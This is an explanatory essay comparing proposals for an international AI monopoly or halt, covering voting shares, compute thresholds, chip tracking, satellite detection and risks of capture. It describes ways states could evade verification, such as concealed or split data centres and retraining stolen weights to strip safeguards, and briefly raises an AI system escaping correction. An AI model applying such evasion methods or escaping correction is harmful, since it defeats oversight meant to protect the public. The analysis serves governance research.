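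| | Intelsat for AGI | Draft agreement on a halt | Open Global Investment, with one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founding countries, including the United States; other countries and large companies can buy in | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible | Shareholders from any country, and a host government |
| What is exclusive | Training above 10²⁷ operations, unless the project approves it | Nothing, since nobody may train above 10²⁴ operations | Nothing by treaty, but the host government favours one company |
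| How it stops rivals | Much larger training runs, and no AI trade with countries that refuse the limits | Chip tracking, research bans and sanctions, then direct disruption | Restrictions on chips, takeovers, and a stake for foreigners in the company's success |
| Votes | By shareholding, with 52% for the United States | A council of the United States and China, which can add members | By class of share, perhaps with a limit on each country's holding |
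| Benefits | Profits for investors, and a tenth of the shares for all countries that keep to the limits | Continued use of existing AI | Profits for shareholders, and tax revenue for governments |

### An American majority

Intelsat began in 1964 as a consortium of countries formed to share communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and the United States held a majority at first. Forethought likes this precedent because a small group reached agreement quickly and others joined later.

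Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important in making chips. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips, in the hope that China might then join. China could buy shares but would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept it as one.

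The project would pay existing AI companies to do the work, and fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The resulting lead is supposed to give the project time to pause at dangerous moments without losing to a rival. If recent trends continue, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, ten times the sum suggested for a European CERN for AI.

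The monopoly would cover only the largest models. Countries could train smaller ones freely, and could train larger ones with permission if the project could verify that those models could not automate much AI research. The threshold would have to fall over time. The draft agreement on a halt cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability shrinks to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

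The United States would have 52 per cent of the voting shares, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. Investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds, which the nine founders could just reach with their combined 67 per cent.

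But companies that buy shares get no votes. If they bought all 23 per cent, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could make major decisions alone too. The summary of Forethought's proposal includes a condition that would prevent this, which is that two-thirds of the founding members must also agree, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits it.

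Gromyko had objected to an Authority in which the Soviet Union would probably lose most votes. Forethought's plan guarantees the United States a majority, on the grounds that the country would not join otherwise. To prevent an American takeover, half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down any of them. A shutdown would not help once someone had copied the weights, so the project would also encrypt them, if technically possible, and require two-thirds of the founders to unlock them.

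Forethought suggests that the United States might accept even these limits in return for shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. US allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments might act differently if they expected AI to start improving itself very quickly.

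The plan is tentative. It is part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of which comes from a line of research that Forethought does not currently plan to continue. Forethought published the plan partly so that governments would have a worked-out design if a crisis suddenly made them want one.

### A halt before any joint project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects a joint project for now because it thinks nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. A single international developer would be under less pressure to hurry, but it would not understand the technology any better than a company does. The institute therefore wants a halt that could last for decades.

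Its draft would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the draft's limit. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller training runs would be unrestricted. The draft would also ban some research, because better methods could otherwise produce dangerous AI below the threshold, though it acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

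A halt could still end in a monopoly. One condition the draft suggests for lifting the restrictions is a cautious, globally monitored AI project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines this option and assumes that the restrictions would still apply to everyone outside the project. It warns that the project might need unprecedented cooperation and, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any single member.

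This order would avoid part of the problem that divided Baruch and Gromyko. Everyone would stop at the same limit before anyone handed over plants or secrets to a new body. The burden would still be unequal, because the United States would lose its technological lead, as the draft acknowledges. Each side would also have to believe that the other had stopped.

### Shareholders instead of member states

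Bostrom's recent proposal, Open Global Investment, is much less ambitious than the joint project he discussed in 2014. He describes it as close to the status quo, since anyone can already buy shares in some of the leading AI developers and their suppliers. He would widen foreign ownership, strengthen company boards, and have the host government promise not to nationalise the company or force out foreign investors.

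The model works with several competing companies or with one. The one-company version resembles a monopoly, because the government could subsidise its chosen firm, let it buy its competitors and restrict their access to chips. But it would not be an international monopoly, since other countries could still start their own projects. Bostrom hopes they would feel less need to do so if they owned part of the leading company.

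He prefers companies to an international body for several reasons. Property law is old and well tested, whereas a new organisation could take years to negotiate and might be too slow to compete. It would also struggle to keep secrets if it hired staff from nearly 200 countries. No international organisation was running a leading AI project when he wrote.

Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. World share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population. This is an argument against nationalisation but not against an international monopoly, which could give every person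 an equal claim and score close to 0. Bostrom accepts that a fairer design is possible, but doubts that those with power and money would agree to it.

Wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000 each. If 1 per cent of the shares were special, their holders would have 91 per cent of the votes. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that voting power should ideally be widespread too.

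The weakest part of the model is the host government's promise. Foreign shareholders would have a claim on profits, but the government could break its promise if it came to see the company as vital to its security. Bostrom suggests putting data centres in several countries, so that the other countries could seize those on their own soil if this happened. The atomic consultants had proposed spreading facilities across countries for the same reason.

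## Whether an AI monopoly would need less monitoring

Under an AI monopoly, inspectors would not have to work out what other people's large computers are doing, but they would still have to find those computers. Finding them is probably the harder job, and it gets harder as developers learn to train models with less computing power.

### The argument for easier monitoring

Under verified limits, the owner of a data centre with 50,000 chips can lawfully use them to answer customers' questions, and breaks the rules only by using them for a forbidden training run. The owner could switch overnight, so inspectors have to know at all times what each large data centre is computing.

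A monopoly would forbid everyone else to have a computer large enough for such a run. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that inspectors would then not need to supervise what states train. Inspectors could report any large computer outside the monopoly without asking what it was for, as the atomic consultants had wanted to do with uranium mines. Emery-Xu and colleagues also think that a flat ban on computers above a certain speed would catch cheats more reliably than rules separating good uses of computing power from bad ones.

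Both an AI monopoly and verified limits would require tracking chips. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect verified limits to need more intrusive surveillance, because inspectors would have less control over who gets the chips.

This argument works only if nobody outside the monopoly needs a large computer, but AI companies need them to run models for their customers. The monopoly could take over every large data centre and sell access. Inspectors would then have no other large computers to supervise, but the monopoly would control much more than training. If it instead let companies keep running models in their own data centres, someone would have to check that they were not training new ones, just as under verified limits.

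As with atomic plants, governments could also ban large computers without creating a monopoly.

### When banning possession helps

Some scholars of arms control argue that two features of a technology strongly affect how hard it is to limit by treaty. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they can do so from a distance, they need few inspections. The second is how widely armed forces and businesses use it. Inspectors of a widely used technology also see a lot of unrelated military and commercial activity, so governments are reluctant to let them in.

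In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles, unlike the space rockets, were in underground silos. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

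Satellites became harder to regulate over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. By then satellites also had so many military and commercial uses that the Americans feared what inspectors might learn. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

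Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses. An inspector at an enrichment plant therefore learns little about a country's tanks or its other industries, which helps explain why so many states admit IAEA inspectors.

A possession rule works best if the forbidden thing looks unlike anything permitted and few people need it for another purpose. Enrichment plants met both conditions in 1946. AI meets them only in part:

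| What a rule might forbid | Can outsiders recognise it? | Who else needs it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factories for the most advanced chips | Yes | A handful of firms run them, but many industries buy the chips |
| Data centres with 100,000 chips | Usually, from satellite images | Companies that run models for many customers |
| Clusters of 1,000 chips | Not easily from outside | Smaller companies, universities and governments |
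| Better training methods | No | Anyone who builds AI, including harmless kinds |

The purpose of military AI software is hidden in its code, and inspectors who could read the code might learn about much else. Chips are a more promising target for monitoring, but a ban on private ownership of large data centres would be costly for the many businesses that rely on them.

### New chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the monitoring of an AI agreement into three jobs. Inspectors must stop known data centres from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go only to known data centres, and find any chips hidden elsewhere.

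A monopoly would mainly help with the known data centres, because it would own more of them. But Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could police these without a monopoly. The inspectors would have constant access to the chips, use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared computations to check that the results matched. If they were still unsure, they could switch the data centre off. A monopoly would therefore reduce intrusion into companies and armed forces more than it would improve the chance of catching them breaking the rules.

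New chips are also fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the specialised packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors at these factories could record each chip and follow it to its destination. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

A country might try to build a secret chip factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible today for the most advanced chips. If less advanced chips become good enough for dangerous training, secret factories will be more practical, though they should still be easier to find than the small data centres they supply.

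### Chips already sold

The search for hidden chips starts with those that companies have already bought. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think that investigators could trace many of the others, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. Investigators who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings where about 15 per cent of the chips are housed, although it looked only for large sites.

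Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty to halt AI development, estimates that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia that researchers often use as a unit for comparing computers.

Satellites can find the largest data centres without the owner's cooperation. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, so it needs large cooling equipment. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out.

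A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an analysis in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images but missed all of the smaller ones. This is only one analysis, its sample included few small sites, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

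Electricity records have a similar limit. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which inspectors could visit one by one. It put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, but millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. A state might put the chips inside an aluminium smelter, which already uses a great deal of power. Others have suggested the seabed, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centres large enough to train leading models.

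A developer could also hide a training run by spreading it over several sites. It could divide 12,000 H100s among twelve sites of 1,000 each, and from outside each site might look like a supermarket. Sending data between sites slows training, but newer methods require less data transfer. Twelve sites also need more staff and suppliers than one, and any of them might reveal the project.

### How small a cluster to cap

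An agreement that forbids smaller computers gives inspectors more places to search. The draft agreement sets its limit at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone with more would have to keep them at a monitored site, where they could still run existing models. The draft therefore restricts possession of unmonitored clusters and use of monitored ones.

The limit is so low because a small computer can do the work of a large one if it has enough time. The draft agreement limits training to 10²⁴ operations. By its calculations, 100,000 H100s could perform that many in under three hours, 1,000 would need about 12 days, and 16 would need two years. Banning large clusters gives inspectors time to find a cheat, but it does not make the training impossible.

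The draft also gives a timetable for finding existing chips. Governments would have clusters of more than 10,000 H100s under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth day, and all those above 16 within two years. Owners would have to declare their chips. Investigators would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records, interview people such as data-centre builders and air-conditioning technicians, visit places with unusual power use, buy chips from owners who wanted to sell, and reward whistleblowers.

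A monopoly would gain control of most of the chips early, because most are in a small number of very large data centres. Inspectors would then face a long search for the small share that remained, which could still be enough for a dangerous project. Once inside a hidden data centre, they would recognise it immediately from the racks and cooling. But to get inside, they would need a right to enter ordinary buildings all over the world, and a monopoly would need that right as much as any other arrangement.

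Under other proposals, inspectors would have much less to search for. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four that set a limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A limit at the top of that range would today affect only very large data centres, most of which inspectors could find by satellite. It is unclear how long such a limit would keep dangerous models out of other hands.

### Why the threshold falls

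Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. If that continues, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ operations after *t* years.

The table converts this into the hardware needed for a 100-day training run. It assumes that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (the rate the draft agreement's timings imply), uses one kilowatt including cooling, and costs what it did in 2025.

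| | Operations needed | H100s for a 100-day run | Power | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 11,600 | 12 megawatts | $360 million |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,900 | 2 megawatts | $60 million |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 megawatts | $10 million |
| In three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 54 | 0.05 megawatts | $1.7 million |

Today such a run needs a data centre that satellites can probably find. In a year it would need one small enough that they would probably miss it, and in three years the equipment would easily fit in a shipping container. A monopoly that began by forbidding clusters of 10,000 chips would eventually have to forbid clusters of about 50 to keep the same model out of reach. It would have to take computers from many more owners and inspect tens of thousands of sites instead of about a thousand.

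A slower rate only delays this. At the threefold annual rate that the draft agreement cites, the run would need only about 430 H100s after three years.

The table may exaggerate how quickly small computers catch up, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times at 10²⁰. The table covers a much narrower range, so the effect should be smaller, but nobody has published the measurements needed to correct for it.

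### Anthropic's disclosure

In an unusual disclosure in December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the American company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Some took far fewer, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better methods.

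Forethought's proposed monopoly would begin at 10²⁷ operations, so it would not have covered any of those models. Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models might not include the strongest ones, which he guessed took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Even if he is right, efficiency gains of sixfold a year would make up that threefold difference in only about seven months.

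A better reason for doubt is that the final training run is a small part of developing a model. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing by the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Leading developers use much of their computing for experiments, and a secret project with 12,000 chips could not repeat them all. It would have to learn the methods from published research, former employees or spies.

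A monopoly might therefore slow the fall in the threshold by keeping its methods secret, as Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest. But people elsewhere would still make discoveries unless an agreement restricted their research. The draft agreement would restrict it, and would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the necessary skills. The atomic consultants had hoped to avoid this kind of monitoring, in which inspectors keep track of where scientists work.

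### Whether a large lead would deter rivals

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a monopoly might need little policing if it were so far ahead that nobody else thought it worth competing. They expect this to be most likely if bigger projects keep gaining an advantage over smaller ones. The leader could also use its AI to speed up its research and extend its lead. They warn that a cap on everyone's development, by contrast, could keep many competitors close together, each tempted to cheat.

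Current leads are much shorter than this would require. According to a 2025 estimate in the draft agreement, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were still some months behind the best models on sale.

The leading companies are further ahead than their products suggest. Anthropic has trained three unreleased models since August 2026, and the one from November scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, according to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also had an unreleased model in November, so no single developer is without competitors, and companies that are months behind are still competing.

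Forethought's international project would seek a longer lead through training runs three to ten times larger. If rivals learn the new methods, a sixfold annual gain in efficiency makes up for a threefold difference in computing in about seven months and a tenfold difference in about 15 months. The rivals would then have reached the level the project started from, though the project would have improved in the meantime and might still be ahead.

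If the monopoly used its lead to pause when models looked dangerous, it would also weaken the deterrent, because each month of the pause would make competing look more worthwhile to others. It would then have to go back to policing them when it most wanted to be careful.

Deterrence also does not stop people who have no wish to be first. Emery-Xu and colleagues make an exception for this case, saying that a monopoly on the most advanced AI must be combined with some worldwide verification if even modest AI helps people to make powerful biological weapons, which they consider likely. They describe a small drug company in North Carolina that used AI to search for poisonous molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, including the nerve agent VX. Making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, but the company produced its list without the most advanced AI.

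This exception removes much of the case for lighter monitoring. A terrorist group does not need the latest model if a two-year-old one is dangerous. Inspectors would then have to look for the small computers that can train or run older models, however far ahead the monopoly is.

### Stolen weights

Inspectors who enforce limits on the size of training runs would not notice the theft of a model's weights, because the thief does not need to train the model. A monopoly would reduce the number of places where someone could steal the most advanced weights, and it might guard them better than several competing companies would. But a single theft could give a country the best model in the world when other countries had given up their own projects.

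Limits on chips would still restrict what the thief could do, because serving millions of users or running a very large number of copies at once takes a large data centre. But a small cluster might be enough to run a few copies for a cyberattack or a weapons project.

The thief could also train the model further, for instance to remove its safeguards. The draft agreement would forbid more than 10²³ operations of additional training on existing models, partly because companies have already released the weights of many of them. At the processing rate the draft assumes, a cluster of 16 H100s, just small enough to escape monitoring, could reach that limit in about ten weeks.

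### Checks that reveal less

Better verification could reduce the monopoly's advantage. One idea is a "proof of training", in which the owner of a data centre records each training run, including copies of the weights at various points. A checker repeats short, randomly chosen parts of the run and sees whether they lead from one copy to the next. If a trusted machine repeats them, inspectors can confirm how the owner trained the model without seeing the weights or data.

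Other designs build the controls into the chips. A chip might stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, or might limit how fast it exchanges data with other chips, which would make large training runs impractical. If such methods worked, companies could keep their data centres and their secrets, which would greatly weaken the main reason for expecting a monopoly to be less intrusive. Neither a monopoly nor controls on chips would be better than the other at finding hidden chips.

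The methods are not ready to replace inspectors. According to the draft agreement, current chips are likely to be vulnerable to tampering by governments, and owners could refuse to install new tracking software. Inspectors would therefore need physical access at first. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that rival states will trust a device only if they can examine how it works, but what they learn might help them defeat it.

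Companies could start with simpler checks. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing between customers, safety work and making models more capable, and that independent auditors check the figures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announces plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Such checks could show how much access companies will give outsiders, but they depend on the companies' cooperation and cannot reveal undeclared projects.

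Some researchers would limit what models can do instead of how much computing goes into them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but notes that loss does not reflect the later stage, when models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A limit on ability would not become outdated as training got cheaper. But inspectors could not measure ability from satellite images or by counting equipment, so they would need access to the models themselves, including those trained on small computers outside a monopoly.

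Cryptographic keys for starting a training run might work better under a monopoly than under a system of verified limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would be more willing to give each other a key to an international body's computers than a key to their own.

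## Objections to an AI monopoly: sovereignty, capture and concentrated power

Even if inspectors could find every hidden computer, governments would still have to trust the one body allowed to keep large ones. They would depend on it for a technology that their businesses and armies already use. One government might take control of the body, or the body might stop answering to any government.

### A larger surrender than in 1946

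Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish between how deeply and how widely a technology changes things. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare and little else, while early computers made small differences in many industries. The researchers expect advanced AI to make large differences in many industries.

A state that joined an AI monopoly would hand over the most advanced version of a technology that its banks, hospitals and armed forces use every day, whereas most states joining the Atomic Development Authority would have given up an industry they did not yet have.

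The monopoly could also learn far more about a government's plans from its defence ministry's questions to an AI model than from an order for reactor fuel. Someone would also have to decide which questions the model should answer. Chinese rules from 2023 seek to stop chatbots from producing content related to the "subversion of state power", according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and few democracies would want a model that followed them. The monopoly could let each country set its own rules for using a common model, but some of the model's behaviour would still come from its training.

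Supporters of a monopoly can offer states guaranteed access to AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues think countries will resist restrictions on AI unless they can enjoy its benefits without having the technology. This is feasible for AI, since people already use models over the internet without possessing the weights. But a guarantee can fail, as Iran found with its share in Eurodif. An AI service also stops as soon as the supplier switches it off, whereas a power station can run for a year or more on the fuel in its reactor. Members would therefore need some reserve, such as an older model that each could run on its own chips.

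States would also remain free to build smaller models. That freedom would be valuable at first, but it would shrink if the monopoly had to lower its threshold as training got cheaper.

Most states have already lost much of the independence they would give up to an international AI monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that AI's economies of scale have left small nations at the mercy of larger ones. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US could do the same to a smaller country. Many governments might therefore be better off with a vote in an international body than relying on American or Chinese companies in which they have no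 vote.

But customers can now switch from one AI company to another, and a monopoly would remove that option. The argument also gives the United States and China little reason to join. Both have leading developers of their own and would lose the most by joining, and the monopoly would need their consent more than any other country's.

### Capture by a state or by the staff

Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state or group of states could capture the monopoly politically and exclude others from its benefits. This would not require military force, because a country that hosted most of the data centres, employed most of the engineers and provided most of the funding would have a great deal of influence, whatever the treaty's terms.

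Voting rules are the obvious protection, but they tend to go out of date. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that international institutions often reflect the balance of power at their creation, and that states contest them more as that balance shifts. The Security Council still has the permanent seats it was given in 1945. Intelsat adapted better. In Bostrom's account, other countries gradually gained power alongside the United States, and one chamber gave every country a single vote. An AI monopoly might not have time to adapt, because its most important decisions could come in its first few years.

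Votes also do little to control what managers do between meetings. Bostrom argues that if AI advances very quickly, no regulatory process will keep up, and much will depend on the competence and values of the people in key positions. He was writing about private companies, but an international body with dozens of member governments would probably be slower to supervise its managers than a single government would be.

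The staff might then use the technology to seize power. As a partial answer, Emery-Xu and colleagues propose keeping the monopoly separate from any military force. An international atomic agency could have made a bomb but would have had no aircraft to drop it, and an AI monopoly might similarly lack the physical means to dominate anyone.

Keeping the monopoly separate from military force is a weaker safeguard for AI than it was for the bomb. A sufficiently capable model could plan operations, run drones and attack computer networks. Bostrom warns that automating police work, propaganda and intelligence analysis could also make coups easier. A monopoly with no soldiers could still threaten to switch off a country's hospitals, and if it supplied the software for its members' armies, it would hardly be separate from military force.

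Secrecy makes the problem worse. As vice president, Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project, and only a handful of congressional leaders did. An AI monopoly would have good reason to hide its training methods from potential rivals, but this would also hide them from the legislators and journalists who might notice an abuse.

### Keys for starting a training run

Emery-Xu and colleagues are more hopeful about cryptographic keys held by several powers. The difficulty is choosing how many keys to require before a training run can start.

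Suppose that five powers hold keys and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a harmless training run. These numbers are invented.

| Keys required | Chance that a harmless run goes ahead | Powers needed to block a run | Powers needed to control the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 1 | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 3 | 3 |

Requiring all five keys protects every holder from the others, but lets any one of them stop the project. If only three are required, the project can continue when one or two holders refuse, but three allied holders can control it. In practice, refusals would not be independent, because allies would often refuse together.

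A key holder also has to know what it is approving. Staff could describe one training run and carry out another, so each power would want its own engineers inside the data centre. This would bring back some of the monitoring a monopoly is supposed to avoid, though only at the monopoly's own sites.

A key that starts a training run gives no control over models that already exist. Bostrom describes an arrangement that would also cover them, in which a data centre keeps working only while enough countries send it signed messages. He suggests it as a way for foreign countries to protect their investments in an American company, but an international body could also use it. Suppose nine countries send messages and any six can shut the data centre down by stopping. Four messages are then enough to keep it running, so four countries could do so against the wishes of the other five.

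All such locks depend on hardware that the host country holds, and its engineers could try to remove the lock or replace the chips. The locks therefore protect better against a partner that wants to cheat secretly than against a host that is prepared to break the agreement openly.

### Data centres that any major power could destroy

Putting the monopoly's data centres where any major power could bomb them would be a safeguard that does not depend on cryptography. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a similar situation already exists by accident, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is highly vulnerable to the leading powers. They also suggest keeping large data centres visible through a rule like the one in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which prohibited deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites.

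A strike would not destroy model weights that someone had already copied elsewhere, much as the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants left the fate of its uranium uncertain. The threat of a strike would therefore be most useful before a training run finished.

The threat might also not be credible. Bombing a data centre on another country's soil could start a war, and it would hurt the attacker's own economy if that economy relied on the data centre. The monopoly could reduce this economic harm by training models at a few exposed sites and serving customers from many others. But a powerful country could still threaten the exposed sites in a dispute unrelated to AI, and small countries could not make such a threat at all.

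### If a host seizes the site or a member leaves

The United States, which hosted the wartime bomb project, broke its promise to keep cooperating with Britain. In the Hyde Park document that rejected Bohr's call for openness, Roosevelt and Churchill also promised that their countries would continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, unless both agreed to end it. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop. The British then built their own bomb at great expense.

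That promise was never a ratified treaty, but Bostrom argues that a treaty would be only somewhat safer. If Congress later passed a law that contradicted the treaty, the other countries would have no remedy in American courts. He thinks foreigners would have better protection as shareholders in a company, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

Payment would be little comfort to a country that lost its share of the world's most advanced AI. Bostrom mentions the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States took from the Sioux in 1876 and 1877 in breach of a treaty. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal in 1980 and awarded about $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. The country would likewise want the AI rather than money, and it would want it much sooner.

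A seized AI data centre could be more useful than a seized atomic plant. The consultants of 1946 hoped that a country would need a year or more to turn a captured plant into an arsenal. A country that captured a working model could use it the same day. Encrypting the weights would help, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model, which gives a determined host country an opportunity to attack.

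If several countries hosted copies of the model and one seized its copy, the others would still have theirs, so none would gain a sudden lead. But the monopoly would then break up into several national projects, each starting from the most advanced model in the world. The resulting race could be more dangerous than the one the monopoly was meant to prevent.

A member that wanted to leave would present a similar choice. If members hold copies of the weights, any member with enough chips could leave and start competing. If they don't, a member that leaves loses access to the models, and a country whose hospitals and tax offices run on them could hardly use its right to withdraw. A copy that was never updated would at least become outdated, perhaps within months, which is a reason to let members keep only older models.

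### Countries outside the founding group

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states of the Global South to hesitate to trust developed nations with such power. Old resentments are only part of the reason. The Carnegie Endowment notes that prominent efforts to govern AI have underrepresented these countries, and that their policymakers talk more about AI's opportunities for development than about its dangers. A health minister in a country with too few doctors, for example, may see a delay in better AI as a greater risk than superintelligence.

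The founders could promise to share the benefits, as Forethought's plan does with a tenth of its shares. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that such formal guarantees can persuade less powerful states to drop out of a race to develop AI. They add that these states may also need security guarantees, because money does not protect a country from a better-armed neighbour.

Countries that dislike the offer could organise a rival. The Soviet Union and other socialist states answered Intelsat with their own satellite system, Intersputnik. The two networks coexisted for decades, but a serious rival would end an AI monopoly. Such a rival would have potential members. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, in July 2026. A monopoly led by the United States and its allies would have to offer these countries more than China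 does, or force them to stay out of the rival.

### One project or several

Economists usually favour competition because it brings faster progress and lower prices. It also exposes mistakes. When several companies build similar models, each has a reason to find faults in the others' work, and customers who get a bad answer from one model can ask another. Under a monopoly, everyone with experience of building the most advanced systems would work for the monopoly, and any flaw in its main model would reach every country at once.

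A single organisation can create some rivalry within itself. CERN has two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, which separate teams built to different designs, and both teams found evidence of the Higgs boson in 2012 before CERN announced the discovery. An AI monopoly could likewise pay competing teams to test each other's models, and could give outside auditors full access. However, the teams would still have the same employer, which could overrule them if it were in a hurry.

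The case for a single project depends on whether one unsafe system could cause a catastrophe for everyone. If so, each additional developer adds another chance of catastrophe. A developer with rivals close behind is also less able to pause and test safeguards. Competitive pressure has already affected how much risk companies accept. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a report that after ChatGPT's success, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take with language models.

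If five competing developers each have an independent 3 per cent chance of building a catastrophically unsafe system, the chance that at least one of them does is about 14 per cent (1 − 0.97⁵). A single project would then be safer even if its risk were three or four times that of each competitor.

The chances are probably not independent, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that almost all modern AI systems rely on the same methods, so an unforeseen flaw in one is likely to appear in the others. If the five developers would all fail together or not at all, the total risk is only 3 per cent, and a single project would lower it only by being more careful than each of them.

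A monopoly's main advantage is thus its ability to stop, but that helps only if it is willing to do so. Governments that had spent a trillion dollars on a project might press for results as hard as shareholders do. When a company refuses to build something harmful, a competitor may build it instead, but a monopoly's decision would hold for everyone, whether it refused or went ahead.

Bostrom takes no side on whether one developer or several would be better. The answer seems to depend mostly on how dangerous the systems are and how much warning people would get. Losing competition is a serious drawback when people can notice and correct a system's mistakes. But if a system might escape correction altogether, having fewer attempts matters more, provided the single developer can show that it would pause.

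### What the United States and China have agreed

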